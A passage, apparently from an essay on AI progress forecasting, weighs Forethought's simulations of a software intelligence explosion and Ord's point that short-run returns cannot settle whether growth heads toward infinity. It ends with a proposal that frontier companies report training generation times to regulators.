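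Flat results are evidence against the expectation that today's systems would already have set off an explosion. They are weaker evidence about what happens after full automation, when Forethought's main simulations begin. In a more gradual version of the simulations, AI at first raises the rate of software progress by only 10%, which would be easy to miss in a company's figures. About a third of the runs of this version fit ten years of progress into one, a larger share than in the main simulations, but Forethought also used more favourable values of r and more distant limits for it.

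Better measurements of the current pace won't settle the matter either. Ord shows that, unless we know the form of the growth equation, returns over a limited period can't confirm or rule out growth towards infinity, because they may rise or fall later. The measurements are also so rough that an r measured at 1.1 could easily be 0.9. He suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for the first large training run and for later reinforcement learning. Companies can measure these times directly, and they would show whether the rounds of improvement were getting shorter.
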